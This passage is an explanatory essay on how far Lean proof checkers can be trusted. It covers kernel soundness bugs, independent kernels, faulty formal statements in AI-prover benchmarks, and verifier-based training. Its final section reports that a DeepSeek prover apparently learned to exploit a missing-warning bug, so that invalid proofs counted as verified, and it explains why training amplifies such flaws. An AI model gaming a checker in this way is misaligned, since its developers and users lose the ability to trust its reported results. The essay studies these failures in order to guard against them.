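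Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but it had a flaw in how it checked projections, the expressions that extract one component from a structure. Each projection includes the name of the structure's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Jeremy Chen had already reported this flaw, and it was fixed about a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar's proof took an expression that the unfixed nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the position that Lean's kernel never examined.

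Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), dated 21 August, describes a further restriction. When a declaration introduces a new type, the kernel now rejects any occurrence of that type whose parameters or universe levels differ from the declared ones. Previously, the kernel didn't check every place where such an occurrence could appear.

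The two flaws, in two different programs, surfaced within days of each other. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both were found then because models had become good enough to find such bugs. If so, more are likely to turn up together.

Kumar seems not to have intended to fool anyone for long. He is a co-author of Candle, a proof checker with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post signed by Max and Thomas, says that he found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses Candle, but it gives no source. Either way, his choice of theorem made discovery almost certain, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts at once. A false lemma deep inside a proof about a company's software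 might not have drawn that attention.

### Other bugs in other kernels

Six days before the fix for the Collatz bug, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a different one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This bug could also make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if the attacker's metaprogram was running in the same process as the kernel. A program in that position already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers judged that the bug gave attackers no new abilities. Comparator's users were safe from it because Comparator doesn't run any of the producer's code in the same process as the kernel.

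The two releases show how much a bug's importance depends on what surrounds the kernel. Both notices describe a way to prove False, but Hulin's bug needed code running alongside the kernel, while the Collatz bug was in the declarations themselves, which comparator passes along unchanged.

Lean isn't unusually prone to bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of their system's critical bugs. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean (Carneiro's kernel written in Lean) and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that some searches had more help from experts than others, so the totals are a poor basis for ranking the systems.

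The zero for Lean's official kernel calls for particular caution because Stérin's search almost certainly ran against a kernel that contained the Collatz bug. After the Collatz case, that bug became a permanent test in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that the official kernel from version 4.28.0 wrongly accepts the test, so the bug was several releases old by July. A search that finds nothing is some evidence that a kernel is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on the searcher's ability, and models were improving quickly.

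Isabelle, which descends from Milner's LCF, has had soundness bugs too. Its creator, Lawrence Paulson, acknowledged this when he wrote about the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog Machine Logic. He added that people have found such bugs in many other proof assistants, and that someone might find a "monstrous" one tomorrow. The question in his title is a fair one to ask about Lean, because Isabelle's usual logic builds inductive types out of simpler definitions, using code outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a false theorem. Lean 3 did something similar for nested types. Lean 4 does this work in the kernel, which made it faster and more general but also led to the Collatz bug.

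Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean's kernel during the whole life of Lean 3. The developers kept the kernel for Lean 4 while rewriting most other components, but they extended it with fast arithmetic on large numbers, built-in projections and nested types, and these extensions introduced bugs. He concludes that designers need a process that catches mistakes, through testing, independent reimplementation or formal verification, because they can't rely on being more careful than their predecessors.

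### When the kernel is right

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published what looked like a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is true, but its only known proofs are enormous. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the trick relied on a flaw in how Lean's compiled code sliced strings. The company found the flaw with the help of GPT-5.6. The flaw affected stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the first release candidate for 4.34.0.

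The proof used native evaluation, so the compiled program's wrong answer became a false axiom. The kernel correctly derived the theorem from that axiom, and could have derived any other statement from it too.

A user could detect this by running `#print axioms` on the Fermat proof, which listed Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth whose name showed that it came from native evaluation. Comparator would reject the proof unless the user had permitted that axiom. A user who checked only for ticks in the editor would have had no warning. The Collatz disproof was more dangerous in this respect, because a kernel bug can produce a proof of False without any suspicious axiom.

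### What is a second kernel worth?

The obvious defence against kernel bugs is to check every proof with two kernels. Suppose that each wrongly accepts 1 invalid proof in 100. If their errors are independent, both accept the same invalid proof with probability

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

A third kernel would bring this to one in a million. The calculation depends on independence, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

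Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and students who had worked separately got the same ones wrong.

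The chance that both kernels fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If each kernel fails 1 time in 100, but the second fails half the time when the first has failed, both fail 1 time in 200, so the second kernel only halves the risk.

Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, but a hostile producer would search for an invalid proof that both kernels accept, which is the more serious difficulty. When an honest author makes a random slip, the risk depends on what fraction of possible slips both kernels would accept. A producer who searches needs only one such proof, however rare they are. Even if each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both kernels, the producer would succeed with enough attempts, just as repeated submissions can eventually get an invalid proof past a fallible reviewer.

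The Collatz case was worse than the arithmetic suggests, because the two kernels didn't need to share a mistake. Lean's kernel ignored the phantom position completely, so F₁ contained proofs with almost any expression in that position, and the producer could use one that nanoda wrongly accepted. A missing check in one kernel can combine in this way with an unrelated flaw in another, and the Lean Language Reference warns that this was possible "by the nature of this bug".

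A second kernel still helped, because a producer needed both kernels to have an unrepaired flaw at the same time. By de Moura's dates, nanoda's repair came before Kumar published, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected his proof. It therefore makes sense to run more than one kernel and keep all of them current, since an outdated copy of nanoda gives producers a growing list of published flaws to exploit.

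### The Lean Kernel Arena

In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena. By 28 November the arena listed 36, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL, x86-64 assembly, TeX and Solidity. It tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that uses features it doesn't support, and the arena counts a crash or a timeout as declining. Checkers are ranked by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, then by speed.

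These were the results for a few of the checkers:

| Checker | Invalid proofs (97) | Valid proofs (150) | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | rejects all | accepts all | baseline |
| nano-lean | rejects all | accepts all | 32 times faster |
| nanoda | rejects all | accepts 148, declines 2 | 2.1 times faster |
| lean4lean | rejects all | accepts 143, rejects 7 | 20% slower |
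| vow-lean-kernel | rejects 84, accepts 2, declines 11 | accepts 116, rejects 1, declines 33 | doesn't finish |

Eleven of the 36 gave the right answer on every test with an expected outcome. Another 16 accepted no invalid proof but declined some tests or rejected valid proofs. The remaining nine accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six.

Six of the nine programs accept the same invalid proof, which tests how recursors compute on nested inductive types. Two pairs among the six have nearly the same name and probably share much of their design, so there may be only four separate mistakes. Four matching mistakes would still be a lot if each program accepted only a few of the 97 tests and failed independently of the others. The arena's tests aren't a random sample, because people add a test when they think a program might fail it, but a hostile producer would choose inputs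 in the same way.

The 36 entries also represent fewer than 36 independent programs. The official kernel appears twice, as a stable release and as a nightly build, and kefir and kefir-wasm are the same version of one program. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel whose developers started from a copy of nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states that lean4lean derives from the official C++ code, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". lean4lean did share the Collatz bug, because its handling of inductive types was a port of the official kernel's.

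AI systems now also write kernels, which makes it easier to produce diverse kernels but harder to judge how diverse they are. Vow is a programming language that Paulo Matos designed for AI agents. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, Claude Code wrote all of Vow's Lean kernel. The kernel is described there as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet it accepts two invalid proofs. Using a new language rules out some errors that come from copying code, but it does less to prevent errors of understanding, especially if the same model writes several kernels or has learned from the existing ones.

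Users who require several kernels to agree also reject some valid proofs. Requiring lean4lean to accept every proof, for example, would block seven of the arena's valid proofs. That may be acceptable when a false acceptance would be very harmful, and a producer can sometimes rewrite a proof so that every kernel accepts it. Speed is less of an obstacle than it once was, since several of the newer kernels are faster than the official one.

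A perfect score rules out only the errors that someone has thought to test for. The arena had no test for phantom parameters until July 2026, so the official kernel could do well there despite the Collatz bug. Carneiro had described this weakness of testing in general terms two years earlier, writing that soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

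### How much of a kernel has anyone proved correct?

Formal verification avoids this problem because it covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. Carneiro's Lean4Lean project consists of a kernel, called lean4lean, and a mathematical description of Lean's rules against which he can prove the kernel correct. The goal is to prove, roughly, that if the kernel reports that expression e has type A, then e has type A by the rules.

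The proof must connect the abstract rules with a kernel written for speed. In the abstract theory, for example, the number 1,000 is zero with the successor operation applied a thousand times. The kernel stores it in binary and multiplies such numbers with fast built-in code. The proof has to show that these shortcuts always agree with the slow definitions.

The kernel must also stop, but Lean's rules permit some computations that never end, as Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel showed. A checker that follows those rules therefore can't be proved to always reach an answer. Carneiro limits lean4lean to 1,000 nested calls, after which it reports an error. In principle, this limit could make it reject some valid proofs, but it was high enough for all of Mathlib.

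The theory had a harder problem. Carneiro had published a proof that an expression has only one type, up to definitional equality, meaning that if e has type A and also type B, then A and B are definitionally equal. He later found an error in the proof. It sorted typing judgments into numbered levels and needed the result of substituting a level-j expression into a level-i one to stay within level max(i, j), but the result could rise as high as i + j. In the 2024 version of the paper, he therefore listed the claim as a conjecture, though he still expected it to be true. His consistency result still holds because the set-theoretic model can be built without the claim, but a correctness proof for the kernel needs it in some form.

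In the published version of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) reports proving parts of the kernel correct. The work also exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The proofs are about lean4lean rather than the official C++ kernel, but he wrote lean4lean to perform nearly the same steps in the same order, so a proof about one is strong evidence about the other. This similarity also makes lean4lean a poor independent check on the official kernel, because the two could share a bug.

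Inductive types are the largest gap. The 2024 version fully implemented them but had little theory of what a declaration should produce. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, written after the Collatz case, Max and Thomas describe nested inductive types as among the last areas still awaiting formalization. The Collatz bug was in the part of the kernel that handles these types.

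## What if the proof is valid but the statement is wrong?

A kernel checks that a proof term proves a formal statement, but it has no information about what the statement's author meant. If the formal statement differs from the intended one, the kernel will still accept a valid proof of the formal statement, so using a better kernel or several kernels won't help.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

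Suppose that a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and asks for a proof that the output is always in order. This program qualifies:

```
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (l : List Nat) :
    (badSort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The program returns the empty list for every input, and an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof needs no axioms, and comparator would accept it if the company had put this theorem in its challenge file.

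The specification didn't require the output to contain the numbers from the input. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input isn't enough, because a program can return a list of zeros. Requiring the two lists to contain the same numbers isn't enough either, because a program can turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The usual specification requires the output to be in order and to contain each number exactly as often as the input does. Only one list satisfies that, so a program that meets the specification must return the correct answer, although the specification doesn't limit how long it takes.

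### Impossible hypotheses and unexpected conventions

A theorem of the form "if H, then P" is true whatever P is when H is contradictory. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerns an endlessly repeating word made of the letters a and b, whose shortest period is N. An early Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. No word could meet the hypotheses, so the theorem had a trivial proof that used no combinatorics. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

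Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean and Mathlib fill in values where a textbook would call the result undefined. Dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of −1. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. None of this makes the logic inconsistent, but a reader who expects the textbook meaning can be misled. Consider the claim that some x between 0 and 2 satisfies

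(x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0.

This is false in ordinary mathematics, because the fraction equals x + 1 wherever it is defined, but true in Lean, because at x = 1 the fraction is 0/0, which Lean defines as 0.

In one problem from the FormalMath collection, a subtraction makes the Lean version of the theorem false. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so M lies inside N, as the theorem is meant to say. But the Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, and their subtraction stops at zero. The formula for N therefore gives 5 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so N loses both 1 and 2. N now lies inside M, and M no longer lies inside N.

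### An audit of five benchmarks

Both problems come from benchmarks that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Each item pairs a problem in ordinary language with a Lean statement, and a system scores a point if Lean accepts its proof of that statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of these benchmarks: CombiBench, FormalMath, miniF2F, ProofNet and ProverBench. Several have more than one version, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total.

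Most of the searching was automatic. A checker looks for a risky expression, such as a division, and tries to prove from the hypotheses that it is safe, for instance that the divisor isn't zero. It reports the expression only if the proof fails. Other checkers search for numbers that make a statement false, for contradictory hypotheses, and for problem files that declare their own axioms.

The checkers reported 4,833 findings, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 subtractions that might stop at zero. Most are only warnings, since a divisor may be nonzero for a reason the checker missed. The audit counts 398 findings as mechanically certified, including 79 counterexamples. Exactly half of the 398 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, where a solver might be able to cite an axiom instead of proving anything. Neither total is an error rate. The audit counts each version of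 a benchmark separately, and two versions of miniF2F contain identical statements, so one defect can appear several times.

Some defects only show up when a person compares the Lean statement with the original problem. A 1983 olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but a Lean version in miniF2F requires only the inequality. Another problem is to prove that the midpoints between 997 points in a plane include at least 1,991 different points. CombiBench's first version omitted the requirement that the 997 points be distinct, which made the statement false, because if they all coincide there is only one midpoint. One ProverBench problem was already wrong in ordinary language because its author had swapped two variables in the solution to an equation.

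Omitting a conclusion makes a theorem weaker and easier to prove, but omitting a hypothesis makes it stronger and harder to prove, because the theorem then has to hold in more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group the two together as omissions that weaken a theorem. One of their main examples is an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map on a vector space V, it asks for a subspace of V that the map sends onto its whole range and in which it sends only the zero vector to zero. The textbook assumes that V is finite-dimensional, the Lean version doesn't, and they call the assumption essential. But the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees such a subspace in every vector space. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise but still true, so even people looking for faulty statements can misjudge one.

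Wrong statements can raise or lower benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects, corrected them by hand, and ran two AI provers on both versions. Neither prover could solve any of the original problems, because the statements were unprovable, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Pass rates fell, however, when the provers attempted a corrected version of ProofNet, in which human editors had strengthened statements that were too weak. The two effects can partly cancel, so a believable score doesn't show that the statements are right. Twenty selected problems and two small models are too few to show how much wrong statements change scores on a whole benchmark.

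### A verified program with two bugs

Software has the same difficulty, and a program also has to run on something. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. That would also be true of a program that copied its input without compressing it, but lean-zip has further proofs about its compression method.

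Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz disproof to a short proof of False, tested lean-zip and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, because he thought it might give up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that test software with many altered inputs to find failures. After about 19 hours and nearly 106 million runs, the fuzzers had found no memory errors in the verified code, but they had found two bugs elsewhere.

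One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files. An archive's header gives the size of the contents, and lean-zip tried to read that amount without comparing it with the file's actual size. A tiny archive whose header gave an enormous size could therefore crash the program. Ordinary unzip programs check the size first. Nobody had stated a theorem about this part, and the theorem about compressing and decompressing doesn't rule out the crash, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed.

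The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for jobs such as reserving memory. If a program requested an extremely large array, the runtime's size calculation could wrap around to a small number. The runtime would then reserve too little memory, and incoming data could overwrite adjacent memory. When Gopinathan wrote in April 2026, every version of Lean 4 released so far had the bug, and a fix was pending.

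The two bugs need different remedies. A theorem about headers with false values would have exposed the first, but no further theorem about lean-zip would have exposed the second, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct. Gopinathan compares his results with a 2011 study that tested CompCert, a verified C compiler. The study found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes but some in the unverified front end. He concludes that verification "works where it is applied", and nearly 106 million runs without a memory error in the verified code are good evidence for that.

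### Questions with a blank in them

Comparator makes sure that a producer has proved the user's statement and not a doctored copy. But some questions can't be written as a complete statement without giving away the answer. The user may want to know whether a conjecture is true, or what number solves an equation. Comparator then allows a definition hole, a definition that the user leaves blank for the producer to fill in. Lean's documentation for comparator illustrates the danger with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture about the zeros of a function:

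```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The user expects the producer to replace the first "sorry" with True or False and prove the equivalence. A producer can instead fill the blank with RiemannHypothesis and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this because the blank has the right name and type, and the proof uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, on every answer of this kind.

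For a yes-or-no question, the user can avoid the blank by writing two challenges, one for the conjecture and one for its negation, and accepting a proof of either. Combining them into one challenge, "the conjecture is true or its negation is", would not work, because that statement can be proved from Lean's standard axioms for any proposition.

Numerical answers are harder to specify. An olympiad problem from 1981 defines a function f by three rules and requires the value of f(4, 1981). If the formal statement leaves a blank for the answer, a producer can fill it with "f(4, 1981)". A user can't require decimal digits instead, because the correct answer is 3 less than an exponential tower of 1,984 twos, which is too large to write out. The version in miniF2F has no blank, but it requires only a rule that leads from one value of f to the next, not the value of f(4, 1981). Somebody therefore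 has to judge which expressions count as an answer.

### Erdős problems that turned out to be easy

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and many now have Lean versions that AI systems can attempt. Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, solved the Lean version of Problem 124 on its own. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In Problem 480, the Lean statement excluded m = 0 instead of n = 0.

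A prover works on the statement as given, so it can find a loophole that a human reader would miss while thinking about the real problem. This makes provers good at exposing faulty statements, provided that somebody is suspicious of an easy proof. Somebody will be suspicious if the statement is a famous open problem, but a trivial proof of an obscure lemma within a long proof looks normal because the lemma isn't known to be hard.

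### OpenAI's mathematics releases

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August 2026, presents ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the repository contained no "sorry", and took this to show that every step was fully verified. But the Collatz disproof had no "sorry" either, and even a flawless proof can prove the wrong statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) is more accurate in saying that a person still has to read twelve Lean statements, because a mistake in translation would leave a theorem that is true but not the intended one. The statements are much shorter than the 249 pages of mathematics that came with them.

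The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had been translated into Lean. If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 results. OpenAI promised to add more translations, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share at about 42% on 29 November.

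The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. A kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so the episode mostly counts against the results without Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of those results to be correct or repairable, but he also worried that some of the proofs contained errors, possibly serious ones.

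In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that he looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and found that only one had been verified in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have saved readers much of the work, because a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the argument and concentrate on the statement. Some of the arguments are nearly unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

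For the results that do have Lean proofs, it is unclear who wrote the formal statements and whether anyone outside OpenAI has compared them with the manuscripts. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had chosen some of the problems itself, because they were so specific. OpenAI didn't reply when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the producer may have chosen the problem, written the formal statement and proved it, leaving comparator no independent statement to check the proof against.

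It is also unclear which results have since been confirmed by outside mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the boldest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in theoretical computer science. At the time of the release, mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them.

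In September OpenAI had also claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model found the solution in about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Lean Kernel Arena now has a test named "navier-stokes-euler", a 1.5-gigabyte file that takes the official kernel about 11 minutes to check. Of the arena's 36 checkers, 27 accept it, eight decline it or run out of time, and lean4lean rejects it. The name suggests a connection with OpenAI's proof, but the arena's results table gives only the file's size and the checkers' results, not the theorem. If the file is OpenAI's proof, 27 checkers have accepted it as valid, but none of them can check whether the theorem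 is the one that the prize asks for.

### Ways to catch a wrong statement

A user can write the statement before seeing any proof, or get it from a trusted third party, so that the producer can't choose a convenient wording. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) called for comparator-ready challenge files for many open problems, so that everyone would know in advance what a solution has to prove. The public leaderboard lean-eval, hosted by Lean, already works this way. People review each new problem before adding it, and comparator checks the solutions automatically.

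Writing the statement first takes expert time, much of it spent on definitions. In Rute's discussion, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems from Google DeepMind, had needed more than 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files that weren't yet in Mathlib. Writing the statement first also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The faulty benchmark statements came from people who were trying to set fair tests, and no producer had tampered with them. It also can't help with results that nobody asked for in advance. Timothy Chow made a similar point in the same discussion, saying that the community can agree on a formal version of a famous conjecture, but an average referee will struggle to tell whether a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a new preprint, even if the author is cooperative.

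Users can test a statement by proving small facts about it, often called sanity lemmas. For the sorting specification, one could try to prove that badSort violates it, and the failure of that attempt would reveal the problem. For the CombiBench theorem, one could try to find a single word that satisfies all the hypotheses. Myers wanted new definitions to come with enough basic theorems to show that they mean what their authors intend. An AI system can do much of this extra work, and nobody has to trust the system because the kernel checks these proofs too. However, people write sanity lemmas only for the mistakes they can imagine. Someone who forgot that 0 is a natural number might still think to look for an example, but someone who misunderstood the original problem will test for the wrong things.

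Automatic searches for counterexamples take even less effort. Isabelle has had tools for this for years, and although they are harder to build for Lean, whose types are more complicated, the checkers from the benchmark audit find simple counterexamples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend turning off a feature that lets Lean treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so that a typo produces an error message instead of a different theorem. A counterexample search can only show that a statement is false, so it would not detect the problem with the specification that badSort satisfies, because the theorem about badSort is true.

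Another option is to have two people formalise the same problem separately, then prove in Lean that their versions agree. This at least doubles the work, and the proof of agreement can be laborious because definitions that mathematicians treat as interchangeable may look very different in Lean. Once both versions have been proved, showing that they are equivalent is uninformative, because any two true statements are equivalent, even Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4. The comparison is informative if it shows that the definitions agree for every possible input, for example that two definitions of "shortest period" agree for every word and every N. Even then, two people can make the same mistake, as the students did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and both will faithfully translate an error in the original problem.

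The remaining option is for an expert who knows both Lean and the subject to read the formal statement and compare it with the intended one, which none of the automatic methods do. The statement is usually short, but its definitions refer to other definitions, and the reader has to follow them until reaching familiar ones. Few people have both kinds of expertise, and the linear algebra example shows that even careful readers make mistakes.

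Language models can do some of the reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two of them on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so an expert would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every real one. Both models did badly on mistranslations, where the Lean statement means something different from the original, and GPT-5.2 did even worse on errors in the original problem. Newer models may do better, but they would still be learned graders, and a producer who can test wordings against such a model can look for one that it passes. It is safer to use the model to decide what the expert should read first than to let it approve a statement.

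## What have AI systems done when a proof checker was their judge?

Developers often train AI provers against the same software that later checks their proofs. The model writes candidate proofs, Lean accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones. If the software has a flaw, training rewards proofs that exploit the flaw just as it rewards correct ones.

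### Why training finds rare flaws

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, released in April 2025. At each training step, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems, or 8,192 in all (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*). A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean reported it as verified and 0 otherwise.

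Suppose a random attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a flaw. Someone who writes 1,000 proofs has about a 1% chance of hitting it, and would probably report it. Training makes 100,000 attempts in just over 12 steps, and then makes the model use the successful trick more often.

The training method compares each proof with the other 31 for the same theorem. In its usual form, if the software accepts k of the 32, each accepted proof gets a score of

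√((32 − k)/k).

A proof scores 1 if it is one of 16 successes and about 5.6 if it is the only one. An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on theorems the model can't otherwise prove.

Hard theorems also raise the proportion of accepted proofs that are invalid. If an attempt produces a valid proof with probability h and gets an invalid one accepted through an exploit with probability g, that proportion is g/(g + h). When g is 1 in 10,000, the proportion is about 0.02% if h is one half, but 50% if h is also 1 in 10,000.

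Searching for a proof creates similar pressure even if the model's weights never change. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a tree search guided by the verdicts of a program called Kimina Lean Server. Such a search can find a flaw by trying many proofs, but unlike training, it doesn't make the model more likely to exploit the flaw again.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

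Ren and colleagues reported that the larger of the two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. The smaller model solved 13 that the larger one had missed. They described this as "skill discovery" because the smaller model often used functions for cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets) that the larger one didn't use.

The paper printed two of the smaller model's proofs as examples, and both were invalid. A day after the announcement, Wang Jingting pointed this out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a forum discussion opened by Andy Jiang. Both proofs did almost nothing except call apply?, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. If the search fails, the tactic leaves a gap that counts as a "sorry".

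Lean should have warned about the gap, but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, an unfinished search combined with a mismatch in universe levels could suppress the warning. Lean then did not record the theorem, so the kernel never checked it. DeepSeek's software apparently treated the lack of an error message as acceptance. When Jason Rute first called this a soundness bug, Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to the kernel, which had not malfunctioned.

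Auguste Poiroux made the first attempt to recheck DeepSeek's released proofs. He ran all the proofs for miniF2F, an easier benchmark, but also missed the problem because his tool relied on the same warning, which was missing. Pietro Monticone then found a faulty proof among them. A few days later, Rute (2025) counted at least three bad proofs in a summary titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench.

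Rute also worked out which checks would have caught them. The command "#print axioms" would have given an error because the theorem didn't exist, and comparing the recorded theorems with a list of those required would also have worked. Building the files again would not have helped, and neither would lean4checker on its own, since it replays only the theorems that Lean has recorded. Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to be wrong in giving this bug as an example of something comparator doesn't address. Comparator looks for each required theorem in the exported solution, so it should reject a solution from which the theorem is missing.

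The smaller model's results on PutnamBench had been a warning sign. It solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs directly but only 11 when it reasoned in words first, although reasoning helped it on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of textbook problems. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have beaten the larger one on some problems because only the smaller one had learned to exploit the tactic.

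DeepSeek corrected its results in a second version of the paper, according to *Prover Agent* (2025). The PutnamBench ranking in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists 47 solutions for DeepSeek instead of 49. The two printed proofs came from the smaller model and weren't part of the 49, so they are probably not the two missing solutions.

*LeanTree* and *Prover Agent* both guard against the bug by rejecting proofs that use `apply?`. That stops this exploit, but a model may find another during training. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available check to decide the training reward. At roughly 20 seconds per check, running comparator on every attempt would take about 45 hours of processor time for 8,192 proofs. A developer can reduce that time by running a fast check first and sending only the proofs that pass to comparator.

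### Two cryptographic libraries

In the DeepSeek case the model wrote only proofs, but an AI agent that works on a whole software project can also edit definitions, assumptions and other files. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that gives a general-purpose coding agent this freedom and checks its work with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus turns claims about a program into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. A programmer can mark an unfinished proof with "admit", which works like Lean's "sorry".

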